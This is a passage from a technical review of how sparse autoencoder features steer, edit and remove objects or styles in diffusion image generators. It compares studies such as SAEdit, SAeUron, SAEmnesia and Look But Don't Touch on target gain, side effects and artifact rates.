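gain = S(edited crop, query) − S(original crop, query)

The side-effect score, LPIPS-out, averages LPIPS over the area outside the object's outline, after widening the outline by 12 pixels. Each score is an average over all valid cases and three random seeds.

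Xu and colleagues compare the retrieved feature with two methods that have more information. The first generates a new picture from the same starting noise, using a prompt that describes the desired result. The second generates pictures from the original and new prompts, takes the difference in average activation over the object, and adds this dense direction to the same layer and region as the feature. In the table below, both scores are multiplied by 1,000, and the rows for single features are averages over the 15 dictionaries used with each generator.

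| Generator | Method | Target gain | LPIPS-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | New prompt | 37.9 | 392.8 |
| | Dense direction | 38.8 | 147.4 |
| | One feature, full query | 21.8 | 160.9 |
| | One feature, query minus reference | 30.6 | 160.1 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | New prompt | 36.4 | 289.6 |
| | Dense direction | 29.0 | 59.5 |
| | One feature, full query | 17.9 | 57.6 |
| | One feature, query minus reference | 19.9 | 52.2 |
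| SANA | New prompt | 39.3 | 421.1 |
| | Dense direction | 34.8 | 219.2 |
| | One feature, full query | 19.8 | 221.7 |
| | One feature, query minus reference | 28.4 | 238.5 |

The reference describes either the plain object, such as "dress", or its original state. With the best dictionary, one feature achieved 86 percent of the dense direction's gain on SANA-Sprint and on SANA, and 78 percent on Nitro. This is a strong result for a method that never sees a picture of the goal. However, the gain is an average rise in similarity, so these percentages don't directly measure how many individual edits succeeded.

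Sparse features compare less favorably with dense directions when side effects are considered. On SANA-Sprint and SANA, the dense direction changed the target more and the surroundings less than the feature did for all 15 dictionaries, even with the better retrieval method. On Nitro, features changed the surroundings slightly less but also had a smaller effect on the target. These figures provide no evidence that a sparse feature is inherently more precise than a dense direction. The feature's advantages are that a person can inspect the patches behind it and can find it without generating the goal first.

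Both kinds of intervention disturbed the surroundings much less than a new prompt did. Rewriting the prompt changed the surroundings about 2.5 times as much as the average retrieved feature did on SANA-Sprint, and about 5.5 times as much on Nitro. Part of this advantage comes from the mask, since a new prompt can affect any part of the picture.

Subtracting the reference raised the gain but did not reliably reduce change in the surroundings. That change fell for 14 of 15 dictionaries on Nitro, for 8 on SANA-Sprint and for none on SANA. This may be because, as the researchers suggest, retrieval selects for detection and not for locality.

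### Choosing the strength after seeing the result

To get these figures, Xu and colleagues try ten strengths in each case, keep the picture with the highest target gain, and report its outside change. A user who has to choose a strength in advance would get a lower average gain.

Picking the best of ten strengths can also produce an apparent gain. If a feature has no real effect on the target and its ten scores vary randomly and independently around zero with a standard deviation of 5, the highest will average about 7.7. The true inflation is probably smaller because pictures at neighboring strengths resemble each other, but its size is unknown because the steering table includes no random or unrelated feature as a control. The comparison with the dense direction is fairer, since that method also uses the best of the same ten strengths.

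The rule can make a feature's side effects look worse than they need to be, because it uses side effects only to break ties in target gain. In the earlier red dress example, doubling the strength from 0.15 to 0.30 added only side effects, so a careful user would stop at 0.15. But if the target gain had been even slightly higher at 0.30, the rule would have selected that strength and recorded nearly twice the side effects. Reporting the highest target gain achievable below a fixed limit on side effects would be more useful in practice.

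The experiment uses SigLIP 2 to find the feature, score the edit and select the edit's strength. If SigLIP 2 mistakes a reddish background for a red dress, it may retrieve a feature that produces reddish backgrounds and then give the edit a high score. The positive scores are therefore weaker evidence than scores from an independent evaluator would be, particularly for small differences between methods.

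The scores also miss side effects inside the object. If the intervention makes a dress red but also gives it long sleeves, the sleeves barely affect LPIPS-out, and the target gain may still be high because the picture shows a red dress. The benchmark can show that an edit stayed in its region, but not that it changed only the color there.

### Using the wrong feature as a control

Xu and colleagues used an unrelated feature as a control in their style experiments. For each of ten styles, they suppressed the feature most associated with it and compared the result with the run that used another style's settings. They then used classifiers to check whether the target style was gone, whether the other nine styles were still recognizable under the same intervention, and whether the object was still recognizable in pictures with no particular style.

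For SANA-Sprint, the selected dictionary removed the target style in 53.8 percent of pictures, while the mismatched feature used as a control did so in 3.5 percent. The classifier also missed the target style in 3.5 percent of pictures without any intervention, so the control had no measurable effect on average. The other styles remained recognizable in 96.4 percent of pictures and the objects in 92.5 percent. Nitro gave a similar result, with 44.0 percent suppression against 1.2 percent for the control.

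This is the clearest evidence in the study that a single feature can have a specific effect. However, it comes from selected dictionaries. Among those that kept both other measures at 90 percent or more, the researchers chose the one with the most suppression, using the same data they report. The averages also hide large differences between styles. On SANA-Sprint, suppression was complete for Van Gogh and almost absent for neon lines.

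The control also shows that much of one L1 dictionary's apparent success on SANA-Sprint came from general damage to style. This dictionary removed the target style in 89.0 percent of pictures, far more than the selected dictionary. But its mismatched feature removed that style in 49.5 percent, and the other styles remained recognizable in only 52.6 percent.

A published style classifier, trained on pictures from another source, identified the correct style in fewer than 10 percent of SANA-Sprint's and Nitro's pictures, so the researchers trained a new classifier for each generator. The new classifiers were only 77.5 and 66.7 percent accurate, so the researchers kept only the ten styles that both recognized reliably. Some pictures that the new classifiers counted as successes still contained visible brushwork or mosaic tiles from the target style.

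### Editing the words instead of the picture

An edit in the text encoder cannot use a mask over the picture. In *SAEdit*, Kamenetsky, Dorfman and colleagues (2025) try to limit side effects by changing only one word's vector. In a picture of a woman and a kid, they can add laughter to the vector for "woman" without changing the one for "kid". Their SAE has 65,536 features and works on the output of T5, a text encoder that both FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 use.

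To find the features for laughter, they encode two prompts, such as "a woman" and "a woman laughing", and record the highest coefficient that each feature reaches on any word. They then divide the values for the second prompt by those for the first and keep the features with the largest ratios. One pair of prompts gave a weak edit with unwanted changes. They therefore repeat the procedure with 100 pairs written by a language model and extract the main direction that the results have in common, using singular value decomposition. This direction d can involve several features. The edited word vector is

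x_new = D(z + ω · d)

where z holds the word's original coefficients, D is the SAE's decoder and ω is the strength. The paper describes ω = 0 as restoring the original vector, but by this formula it restores only the SAE's reconstruction of it.

Combining many pairs strengthened the edit but did not make it precise. In one example, the combined direction for making a woman look angry also changed her hair color, her necklace and the texture of her dress. These details stayed the same only when the researchers applied the edit weakly at first and more strongly in later denoising steps. They also note that removing a few features from the direction by hand sometimes gives a cleaner edit.

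In a larger comparison, Kamenetsky and colleagues applied six to eight edits to each of 63 pictures of people, for a total of 432 edits at several strengths. They measured preservation with LPIPS over the whole picture. They measured the intended change with a score based on visual question answering, in which a vision-language model judges how well the picture matches the target prompt. Their method balanced the two better than the alternatives, including Concept Sliders, which trains a small addition to the generator for each edit.

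The SAEdit study also collected human judgments, which few of these studies do. Participants made 390 pairwise comparisons between SAEdit and four other methods that use the same generator. They preferred SAEdit overall in 70 to 93 percent of comparisons, but preferred it for preserving the original picture in only 59 to 73 percent. The 59 percent was against FluxSpace. If the judgments were evenly divided among the four methods, that figure has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so it barely differs from an even split. Participants preferred SAEdit's adherence to the prompt over FluxSpace's 92 percent of the time. The human judgments therefore support the automated results much more firmly on control than on locality.

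Other work on text encoders is mainly about control. Olson and colleagues steer Stable Diffusion through its text encoder and built an automated pipeline to find attributes that people can interpret. Kim and Ghadiyaram's Concept Steerers can change styles and attributes, but the evidence is for steering all of a concept's features together, not any single feature.

Some side effects in SAEdit come from associations that the generator has learned. Adding a beard to a woman turned her into a man, and making a dog green also made it look like a cartoon. Kamenetsky and colleagues suggest that the SAE cannot fully separate concepts that are entangled in the underlying model. Both side effects alter the object being edited, so a measure of change in the rest of the picture, such as LPIPS-out, would miss them.

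## How do the layer, the denoising step and the prompt change a feature's effect?

A decoder direction is a fixed list of numbers, but its effect on a picture depends on everything the generator computes afterward. Lei and Yao (2026), in *SharedSAE*, describe this dependence with derivatives. Let ε be the noise that the network predicts. Adding a small push s · fᵢ at some block changes the prediction by approximately

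Δε ≈ J · s · fᵢ

where J is the matrix of derivatives of ε with respect to the activation at that block. J differs between blocks, denoising steps, prompts and half-finished pictures, so the same feature at the same strength can have different effects. Each step also passes its result on to the next, which gives an early change more steps in which to grow or fade than a late one.

### Layout comes early and style later

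In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025), Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi studied how a feature's effect depends on the denoising step in Stable Diffusion 1.4, a U-Net generator, using 50 steps. They trained separate SAEs, each with 5,120 features, at the start, middle and end of denoising in three blocks.

To label the features, they generated pictures from 40,000 prompts and used detection and segmentation models to outline the objects. They then compared each outline with the region where a feature was active, using intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. They gave a feature an object's label if the IoU exceeded 0.5.

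The researchers used these labels to predict where objects would appear before the picture existed. At each position, they converted the labels of the most active features into a word embedding and compared it with the embedding of a noun from the prompt. The closely matching positions formed a predicted outline, which they compared with the object's outline in the finished picture. They did this for 5,000 prompts not used for training or labeling.

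Predictions from the U-Net's middle-block activations had an IoU of about 0.26 at the first denoising step. Two outlines of equal size reach this value when they share about 41 percent of their area. At that step, the network's estimate of the final picture shows nothing recognizable. By the middle of denoising, the predictions were nearly as accurate as they would get. But objects tend to sit near the center of pictures, so even a guess that ignored the activations would overlap with many of them, and it is unclear how much of the 0.26 comes from the features.

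To test whether features can control a layout as well as predict it, Tinaz and colleagues tried to confine an object to one quarter of the picture. They added the directions of the object's features in that quarter and subtracted them elsewhere. They used ten objects and all four quarters, and checked with a segmentation model whether the object's center was in the intended quarter. In a second experiment, with 1,000 prompts, they added across the whole picture a feature for a cartoon look, for sea and sand, or for paintings. They intervened in the middle block in both experiments.

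| Stage of denoising | Object in the intended quarter | Pictures closer to the target style | Average gain in CLIP similarity | LPIPS from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

Moving objects worked well only in the early stage of denoising, given that chance alone would put an object in the intended quarter of the picture 25 percent of the time. In the middle stage, an intervention could still change what was at a position without moving anything. When the researchers tried to move a large book to the top left of a picture, the book stayed where it was and a teacup in the top left turned into another book.

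The nominal strength used to move objects also differed between stages. It was 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle stage and 1,000 in the final stage. Weaker interventions may explain part of the decline, but probably not all of it, because the middle-stage interventions were already strong enough to distort pictures.

The style experiment used similar intervention strengths at all stages, from 8 to 10. Early interventions changed the pictures most but produced little of the intended style, because they mainly rearranged the scene. The 78 percent success rate for the final stage makes the effect look larger than it was, because any rise in CLIP similarity counted as a success, however small, and the visible changes were limited to minor textures.

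Each stage has its own dictionary, so this experiment doesn't follow one feature through time. The researchers matched features between dictionaries by comparing their labels. An index identifies a feature only within its own dictionary. The sea-and-sand feature has index 524 in the middle-stage dictionary, and its closest matches have index 2366 in the early one and 2349 in the final one.

Diffusion transformers have a similar early window. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) studied FLUX.1 Schnell, a fast version of FLUX.1, with four denoising steps. The model's first 19 blocks keep the prompt's and the picture's vectors in separate streams, which exchange information through attention. They trained transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict the output of one part of the network from its input, and used them to calculate how much each earlier feature contributed to a later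 one.

The text stream supplied an average of 89.9 percent of the contributions to 20 features in the picture's stream at the first denoising step, but only 5.4 percent at the last. Suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2 percent of pictures, while suppressing them during the last two steps never removed it. By then, the half-finished picture already contains a cat, and the network uses that instead of the prompt. The test does not show whether changing features in the picture's own stream could still remove the cat in those late steps.

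The timing also varies between generators. Mazur and colleagues repeated the measurement at matching noise levels in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, where the text stream still supplied 36.1 percent of the contributions at the last step. A rule such as "intervene in the first half" may therefore need adjusting for each model.

### Different blocks do different jobs

When SDXL Turbo makes a picture in a single denoising step, the work can't be divided between early and late steps. Surkov and colleagues found that it is divided between the network's blocks instead. Eleven blocks receive information from the prompt, and switching off four of them had the largest effects. The table below lists these four in the order the network runs them.

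| Block | Apparent role | Similarity to "texture" | Color spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | Layout, including object size and framing | 0.16 | 86.2 |
| mid.0 | Unclear, with subtle effects | 0.14 | 84.7 |
| up.0.0 | Local details | 0.18 | 86.3 |
| up.0.1 | Color, texture and style | 0.20 | 73.8 |

The roles are based mainly on looking at pictures, but the last two columns support the role given to up.0.1. For the texture score, the researchers switched on one feature at a time with an empty prompt and measured the CLIP similarity between the resulting image and the word "texture". Features in up.0.1 scored higher than photographs of real textures, which averaged 0.18. The color spread measures how much the colors vary within the regions where a feature is active, so a low value means the feature responds to regions of similar color.

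The edits in RIEBench, their benchmark of paired prompts, partly fit this pattern. For changes of color, material, background and style, the ranking selected more features from up.0.1 than from any other block, and for the remaining edits it selected most from up.0.0. It rarely selected features from down.2.1, even though these had strong effects when the researchers switched them on by hand. This may be because the two images in each pair usually have much the same layout, so a ranking by differences would miss even powerful layout features.

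Features in up.0.0 also seem to depend on other blocks. With an empty prompt, they produced abstract pictures with no clear relation to the pictures that normally activate them. In a suitable scene, intervening on them could edit details such as the buttons on a suit. An intervention on a detail feature can therefore fail because the rest of the network has not generated a scene where that detail fits.

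Lei and Yao tracked the activity of features for individual concepts over 50 denoising steps in the full SDXL model. The share of this activity in down.2.1 shrank over the steps, while the shares in mid.0 and up.0.1 grew. For a train, a bench, a horse and an airplane, prominent features in down.2.1 were active early and faded as others in up.0.1 became more active. The best block to intervene in may therefore depend on the step.

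*Revelio* (Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram, 2025) also compares layers and denoising steps, using sparse autoencoders and small classifiers trained on the activations of several diffusion models. Such classifiers can detect where visual information is, but they don't show what changing it would do.

### Features learned from one step also work over many

Surkov and colleagues trained their SDXL Turbo dictionaries only on activations from one-step generation, but the features also work in longer runs. The strongest evidence is for four-step generation, which they used for RIEBench. SAE features from these one-step dictionaries outperformed neurons on that benchmark.

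The evidence for the full SDXL model is weaker. The dictionaries still explained much of the variance in its activations throughout a 20-step run, and the researchers published examples of successful interventions over 25 steps. In one, a feature for tiger texture changed the face of a pirate. Starting the intervention later preserved more of the original picture, and features in up.0.1 began to take effect later than those in down.2.1. In FLUX.1, features learned from one step of the Schnell version also changed pictures in its four-step mode and in FLUX.1 Dev, a 25-step version. For both SDXL and FLUX.1, these examples show that transfer is possible, but a success rate would be needed to judge how reliable it is.

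Surkov and colleagues also found that the active features overlap heavily between one step and the next, but small changes can add up, so the first and last steps may use different features. Lei and Yao compared a concept's top five features in down.2.1 at each later step with those at the first step, and found that the overlap fell from 0.746 to 0.485 over the run. A feature that represents a concept well at the start may no longer be among its top features at the end.

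The starting noise also affects which features are selected for an object. Lei and Yao selected the ten features most associated with each of eight objects, then repeated the selection with the same prompts but different noise. The average overlap, measured as the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both lists, was 0.525, which means the two lists of ten shared about seven features. Splitting the prompts into two random halves gave 0.811, or about nine shared features. Lei and Yao therefore average over several noise samples before choosing features.

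### Dictionaries that account for time

A separate dictionary for each step fits that step well, but its indices can't be compared with those of other steps. Pooling all steps into one dictionary, as Cywiński and Deja did, keeps the indices comparable but ignores the way activations change as the noise disappears. Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *TIDE*, proposed a middle way for diffusion transformers. Before the SAE encodes an activation x, they adjust it according to the denoising step t:

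x_mod = x · (1 + a(t)) + b(t)

The scale a(t) and the shift b(t) are learned. For example, if one entry of the activations is typically twice as large at a late step as at an early one, a scale of −0.5 at the late step brings it back to the early range. The encoder can then use the same weights at both steps.

Information about the denoising step improved reconstruction modestly on PixArt-α, the transformer that Huang and colleagues studied. Across its 28 layers, the average squared reconstruction error on new data fell from 0.0126 to 0.0102, and the cosine similarity between the original and reconstructed activations rose from 0.962 to 0.964. Mazur and colleagues found a larger benefit in FLUX.1's text stream, where transcoders without this information had twice the error or needed several times as many active features.

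Better reconstruction doesn't necessarily make edits more predictable. Huang and colleagues show edits that remove rococo ornament from a building and make a boy look older, but they acknowledge that high-quality editing in complex scenes is still difficult.

Lei and Yao extend the idea to blocks as well as steps. They train a single dictionary of 10,240 features on all 50 steps of SDXL and the same four blocks that Surkov and colleagues studied. It explained about 60 percent of the variance, compared with 51 percent for four separate dictionaries trained on one-step generation, although each method was tested on activations from its own setting. Their method makes small adjustments for each block and step before or within the encoder but uses the same decoder throughout, so a feature's index always refers to the same decoder direction. The feature's effect can still vary, because J depends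 on the block and the step even when fᵢ does not.

*Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* represents each feature as a trajectory, with a direction for every sampled step. Because much of an activation carries over from the previous step, the method uses a linear formula to predict each activation from the one before. It then trains the SAE on the first activation and the prediction errors. This encourages features to mark when something new appears in the image. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, 64 percent of the features had at least three fifths of their effect, by the study's measure, at a single transition between sampled steps, compared with 4 percent without the linear prediction.

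To check whether these moments are accurate, the researchers switched the prompt partway through generation, for example from "cat" to "tiger", at one of four times. They then estimated the time of the switch from the five features whose coefficients changed most. The estimate was correct in 60 percent of 1,160 cases, compared with 25 percent expected from guessing. Estimates from the SAE trained without the prediction step were no better than guessing. This is good evidence that the features record when a change happened, but the test does not show that intervening on them at that time would cause the same change.

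### The prompt has to suit the feature

To obtain a usable dictionary for FLUX.1, Shabalin and colleagues rotated the activations to align their main directions of variation with the axes, then gave every axis the same variance. This rescaling reduced the share of dead features from more than 99 percent to less than 30 percent.

A feature's effect could depend on the prompt. One feature was most active in anime-style pictures, and adding its direction had an effect with the prompt "A cartoon" but not with "A person". Subtracting features removed only small details and required much more complex prompts. The researchers suggest that a feature in a later layer has little effect unless the earlier layers have already produced something related to it. They added features during only the first five of seven denoising steps, because intervening in all seven caused noticeable artifacts. These observations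 come from individual examples, so they don't show how common these problems are.

To see how a network could produce this result, suppose a later neuron draws large anime eyes and its activation is max(0, c + a − 1), where c is how cartoon-like the picture already is and a is the anime feature's contribution.

| Prompt | c | Without the push (a = 0) | With a = 0.5 | With a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
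| "A cartoon" | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| "A person" | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

The push of 0.5 is the same in both rows, but with "A person" it isn't enough to activate the neuron. The relevant entry of J in the earlier formula is zero there. A push of 1.5 would be enough, but in a real network such a strong push could also disturb many other things.

Mazur and colleagues found a case in which one feature's effect depends on whether others are active. In FLUX.1, a text feature that responds to the word "dog" appears to inhibit the features for cats. They tested it on 36 pictures of dogs, from 12 scenes with three noise samples each. Reversing the feature never produced a cat. Suppressing the dog features removed the dog from 29 pictures but produced a cat in only one. Doing both turned the dog into a cat in 13 pictures, even though each intervention was weaker than when used alone. Because the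 strengths differed, the comparison doesn't isolate the contribution of the "dog" feature.

The same features can therefore have very different effects under different prompts. Mazur and colleagues suppressed one feature for red regions and three text features for typically red objects, to get unusual colors such as a white stop sign. Across eight prompts with 30 noise samples each, this raised the share of pictures with the requested color from 36.2 to 82.1 percent. It also made the object unrecognizable in 13.8 percent of the pictures, or about 33 of 240. These included all 30 pictures for the prompt "a blue strawberry on a white plate", but only about three of the 210 for the other seven prompts.

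## Why can a feature detect an object and still fail to remove it cleanly?

Removal is a hard test of whether a feature controls what it detects. The object has to disappear, something plausible has to fill the space, and the rest of the picture has to stay the same. In RIEBench, sparse features outperformed the alternatives on every type of edit except deletion. Researchers who study removal usually call it concept unlearning, and they aim to stop a generator from producing something unwanted, such as an artist's style, without retraining it from scratch.

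### Suppressing an object's features

Much of the evidence comes from UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of 20 objects and 50 styles. It includes a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on them and classifiers that recognize them. A typical prompt asks for an image of a bear in a cartoon style. After a method is used to remove bears, the benchmark reports three percentages: how often the classifiers fail to find a bear in images whose prompts ask for one, how often they recognize the other objects, and how often they recognize the styles.

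SAeUron, Cywiński and Deja's method, relies on features that detect objects well. To check this, they recorded the features' coefficients in the pass that doesn't receive the prompt, so that the object could not be read directly from the words. They then identified the object from the five examples with the most similar coefficients. Accuracy was high at most denoising steps, even with only the few features selected for each object. In their example pictures, butterfly features are active on the butterfly regardless of background or style.

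To remove an object, SAeUron uses the update rule described earlier to make the coefficients of that object's features negative wherever they are above average. When it removed styles the same way, the classifier missed the removed style in 96.8 percent of pictures and still recognized the other styles in 98.7 percent and the objects in 98.1 percent.

Objects were harder to remove cleanly. The classifier missed the removed object in 84.2 percent of pictures and recognized the other objects in 90.1 percent, but it recognized the style in only 76.8 percent. The classifier's own errors can't explain the low figure for style, because it recognized the style in 99.6 percent of pictures when the objects were removed with SalUn, a method that fine-tunes selected weights of the generator. Suppressing an object's features therefore often damaged the style as well.

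The benchmark also favors SAeUron, because SAeUron's SAEs were trained using prompts about the same objects and styles that the benchmark tests. When Cywiński and Deja trained an SAE on only half of the styles, removal succeeded in 99.8 percent of pictures for those styles but in only 51.0 percent for the rest.

### One feature per object

An SAE may spread an object over several features, so that suppressing one or two leaves part of the object behind. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *SAEmnesia*, tried to prevent this by tying each object and style to a single feature. They start with an ordinary SAE, pick the feature with the highest selection score for each concept, and continue training with labels taken from the prompts. The main addition to the training loss is

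L = −log σ(v), where σ(v) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵛ)

Here v is the encoder's value for the assigned feature before TopK. The term applies only when the concept is present. It falls from 0.69 at v = 0 to 0.05 at v = 3, so training makes the feature respond strongly to its concept. Two smaller terms keep activations sparse and discourage object features from rising and falling together with style features.

This training concentrated each concept as intended. For flowers, the highest selection score of any feature rose from 0.017 to 0.040, and across the 20 objects a single feature was nearly as good for classification as the whole dictionary. Removal also improved: the classifier missed the removed object in 94.7 percent of pictures, compared with 87.2 percent when the researchers reran SAeUron from its released code. Recognition of styles rose from 74.1 to 88.5 percent. Tuning was also simpler because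 only the strength had to be chosen, so there were 7 settings to try per object instead of 210.

When SAEmnesia removed nine objects together, it succeeded in 92.4 percent of cases, compared with 64 percent for SAeUron, but recognition of everything else fell to 60.9 percent, compared with 48.4 percent for SAeUron. Similar objects also still shared features: one feature was the most active for both cats and dogs at 10 denoising steps, the same number as in SAeUron. The term that discourages correlation applies only between objects and styles, so it does not separate two animals.

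This kind of training is also limited because all three added terms depend on v, which the encoder computes. Only the usual reconstruction loss changes the decoder direction, which an intervention uses. SAEmnesia therefore trains detection directly but control only indirectly, and its training doesn't measure how suppressing a feature changes the picture. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) takes a related approach, letting a concept use many features but training the SAE so that different concepts produce clearly different patterns of coefficients.

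### Damage that the accuracy scores miss

If removing a bear leaves a gray smear, the removal still counts as successful because the classifier finds no bear. In *Look But Don't Touch* (June 2026), Cassano and colleagues therefore examined the images themselves and the activations behind them. They tested SAeUron, SAEmnesia, G-SAE and a method that used the dictionary Surkov and colleagues had trained for SDXL Turbo. G-SAE, which they adapted from language models, trains SAEs with labels.

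The vision-language model Qwen2-VL-7B checked each picture for artifacts. Its instructions listed three kinds: a large blob that breaks with the surrounding style, a picture that is mostly one color, and a faint ghostly shape on a flat background. Without intervention, it found artifacts in 2 percent of 1,020 pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 1 percent of 1,020 pictures from SDXL Turbo. With the interventions, it found them in 43 to 61 percent of pictures.

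The researchers also compared the individual values and vector lengths of activations with and without the intervention, at positions where the SAE had detected the object. The table gives the percentages that fell outside the generator's normal range at the median strength.

| Method | How it changes an activation | Values out of range | Lengths out of range | Pictures with artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
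| SAeUron | Replaces it with an edited reconstruction | 27.6% | 51.3% | 57.0% |
| SAEmnesia | Replaces it with an edited reconstruction | 28.0% | 44.7% | 49.8% |
| G-SAE | Adds a multiple of a decoder direction | 18.8% | 99.5% | 43.1% |
| SDXL Turbo dictionary | Adds a multiple of a decoder direction | 83.7% | 100% | 61.0% |

Normal vectors had lengths of around 100, while some of the altered ones reached about 1,000. The later layers never learned to handle such out-of-distribution activations.

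The table shows that reconstruction error cannot fully explain the spoiled pictures. This error arises when a method replaces an activation with its reconstruction, but G-SAE and the SDXL Turbo dictionary keep the original activation and only add a direction to it. They still pushed activations out of range and produced many artifacts.

However, these measures of range do not reliably indicate the amount of damage. Nearly all of G-SAE's altered vectors had abnormal lengths, yet it had the lowest artifact rate of the four. The figures for SAEmnesia may also overstate the shift in normal use. The median appears to be taken over all the strengths the researchers searched, which gives −15. The strengths selected for SAEmnesia averaged −6.6, and only two of the 20 objects needed −15 or stronger.

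The automated artifact rates for SAEmnesia are probably too low. Eighteen annotators looked at 150 pictures, divided between the unmodified generator, SAEmnesia and the replacement method described below. By majority vote, they found artifacts in 90.7 percent of SAEmnesia's pictures and in none of the unmodified generator's. Qwen2-VL's automated rates for the same pictures were 39.5 and 10.0 percent, respectively. The annotators agreed well with each other (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

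### Why setting a feature to zero is often too little

The weakest way to remove a feature is to set its coefficient to zero. SAeUron and SAEmnesia make it negative instead, because weak interventions often leave the object in place. In a series of horse pictures from *Look But Don't Touch*, weak interventions leave a recognizable horse and strong ones cause severe artifacts.

One likely reason is that the generator represents an object redundantly. Suppose a later layer draws part of a horse wherever the coefficients for "horse", "mane" and "legs" add up to more than 4. On the neck, they are 6, 5 and 1. Setting "horse" to zero leaves a total of 6, so the neck stays, and "horse" would have to fall to −2 to remove it. On the flank, the coefficients are 6, 1 and 1, so setting "horse" to zero is enough. If the strength needed for the neck is applied to the flank too, "horse" falls to −2 there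 as well, which is lower than necessary and a value the encoder never produces.

The update rule that SAeUron and SAEmnesia share can make this worse. It multiplies the old coefficient by the strength γ and by the feature's mean on pictures of the object, so a feature that is twice as active gets a new coefficient about four times as large. With γ = −5, a coefficient of 2 becomes −20 if the mean is 2, while a coefficient of 4 becomes −80 if the mean is 4. The rule also has a sharp threshold at the feature's overall average, so a position just below it keeps its coefficient while a neighboring position just above it can jump to a large negative value. These jumps may be one source of the blobs.

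This would help explain why the nominal strength predicts damage so poorly. In the rerun of SAeUron, the selected strength was −10 for birds and −20 for humans, yet Qwen2-VL found artifacts in 98.0 percent of the pictures with birds removed and only 31.4 percent of those with humans removed. This comparison assumes that *Look But Don't Touch* used the rerun's strengths, which is likely because the accuracy scores are identical. Those strengths averaged −21.3, compared with about −12.5 in the SAeUron preprint, so the original settings might have caused fewer artifacts.

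The decoder direction may represent more than the object. An SAE has to rebuild each activation from a few features. If most horses in its training pictures stand on grass, it can use one fewer feature by including some grass in the direction for "horse". The feature would still detect horses well, but subtracting its direction would also remove some of the grass. This is a conjecture, but it would fit the loss of style when SAeUron removed objects.

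### Using features only to find the object

Cassano and colleagues concluded that features should locate the object while something else removes it. Their alternative, called patch embedding replacement, works in three steps:

1. The SAE encodes the activation at every position, and the method marks the positions where one of the object's features is above its average.
2. The method widens the marked area by one position in each direction.
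3. It overwrites the activation at each marked position with a copy from a randomly chosen unmarked position in the same picture.

If every position is marked, the method uses random noise instead. It doesn't use the SAE's decoder and has no strength to tune. The copied activations should be within the normal range because the generator has just produced them.

Each cell in the following table gives the number for the original method, then the number for replacement using the same SAE.

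| SAE | Target no longer recognized | Other objects recognized | Styles recognized | Pictures with artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 87.2% → 85.4% | 85.6% → 81.1% | 74.1% → 86.6% | 57.0% → 16.3% |
| SAEmnesia | 94.7% → 91.4% | 91.4% → 91.9% | 88.5% → 98.0% | 49.8% → 15.5% |
| G-SAE | 78.1% → 94.0% | 96.1% → 96.1% | 95.6% → 95.9% | 43.1% → 22.5% |
| SDXL Turbo dictionary | 13.9% → 14.4% | 85.6% → 86.1% | not measured | 61.0% → 8.0% |

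For the three SAEs on Stable Diffusion 1.5, artifacts fell by about half or more, while removal succeeded much more often with G-SAE and only slightly less often with the other two. This is strong evidence that these SAEs' features had located the objects well enough and that much of the damage came from how the original methods used them.

Human judgments also favored replacement. In the earlier group of 150 pictures, the annotators found artifacts in 10.0 percent of those made with replacement. In a second study, 26 people compared 47 pairs of pictures from SAEmnesia with and without replacement. They preferred replacement in 885 of 1,183 judgments and the original method in 42. The remaining 256 were ties, but in 231 of these the person rated both pictures as bad, so replacement often failed too.

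The SDXL Turbo result is much weaker evidence. Replacement cut artifacts from 61 to 8 percent but did not improve removal, since the classifier still recognized the object in about 86 percent of pictures with either method. One possible reason is that the researchers intervened in up.0.1, a block that Surkov and colleagues had linked to color, texture and style. The classifiers were also trained on Stable Diffusion 1.5's pictures, so they are less reliable on SDXL Turbo's.

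Results varied widely between objects. With SAeUron's features, replacement reduced the artifact rate from 98.0 to 3.9 percent for birds and from 74.5 to 5.9 percent for bears. For dogs it fell only from 56.9 to 52.9 percent, a difference of two pictures out of 51, and for humans it stayed at 31.4 percent. Cassano and colleagues attribute such differences to how well the SAE detects each object. If they are right, detection was also part of the problem for dogs and humans.

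The need to widen the mask also weakens the claim that features locate objects reliably. Replacement using SAeUron's features removed the object in 49.1 percent of pictures without widening and in 85.4 percent after widening by one position. The researchers suggest that information about the object spreads into neighboring positions, where the features do not detect it. In a separate comparison using SAEmnesia's features, copying from the nearest unmarked position removed the object in 59.5 percent of pictures, while copying from a random one removed it in 77.8 percent. The nearest positions may still carry traces of the object.

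Even the better results leave artifact rates at 15 to 23 percent in Stable Diffusion 1.5, compared with 2 percent without intervention. An activation can be normal but in the wrong place, as when a piece of sky is copied into the middle of a lawn. Keeping each activation within its usual range therefore reduces the damage but does not ensure a coherent picture.

Replacement also loses much of features' appeal for editing. It overwrites everything at a position, so it cannot add an object or make a dress slightly redder. Removing a hat this way may also remove the hair around it. The feature is now used to select a region, as a segmentation model does, although an SAE can work inside the generator while the picture is still noisy.

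### Features that are active in the same place

Locating an object does not show what each feature contributes to it. Gu and colleagues (November 2026) developed RecSAEI for cases where several features are active on the same parts of the same pictures. The method edits one feature in an image-recognition network and decodes the result into a picture. They show two features with nearly identical activation patterns, where one controls whether a visual pattern is present and the other controls how dense it is. Another feature could have represented a pale tail, the tail's pose or a bird in flight. Increasing it made the tail whiter, suggesting that the feature represents color.

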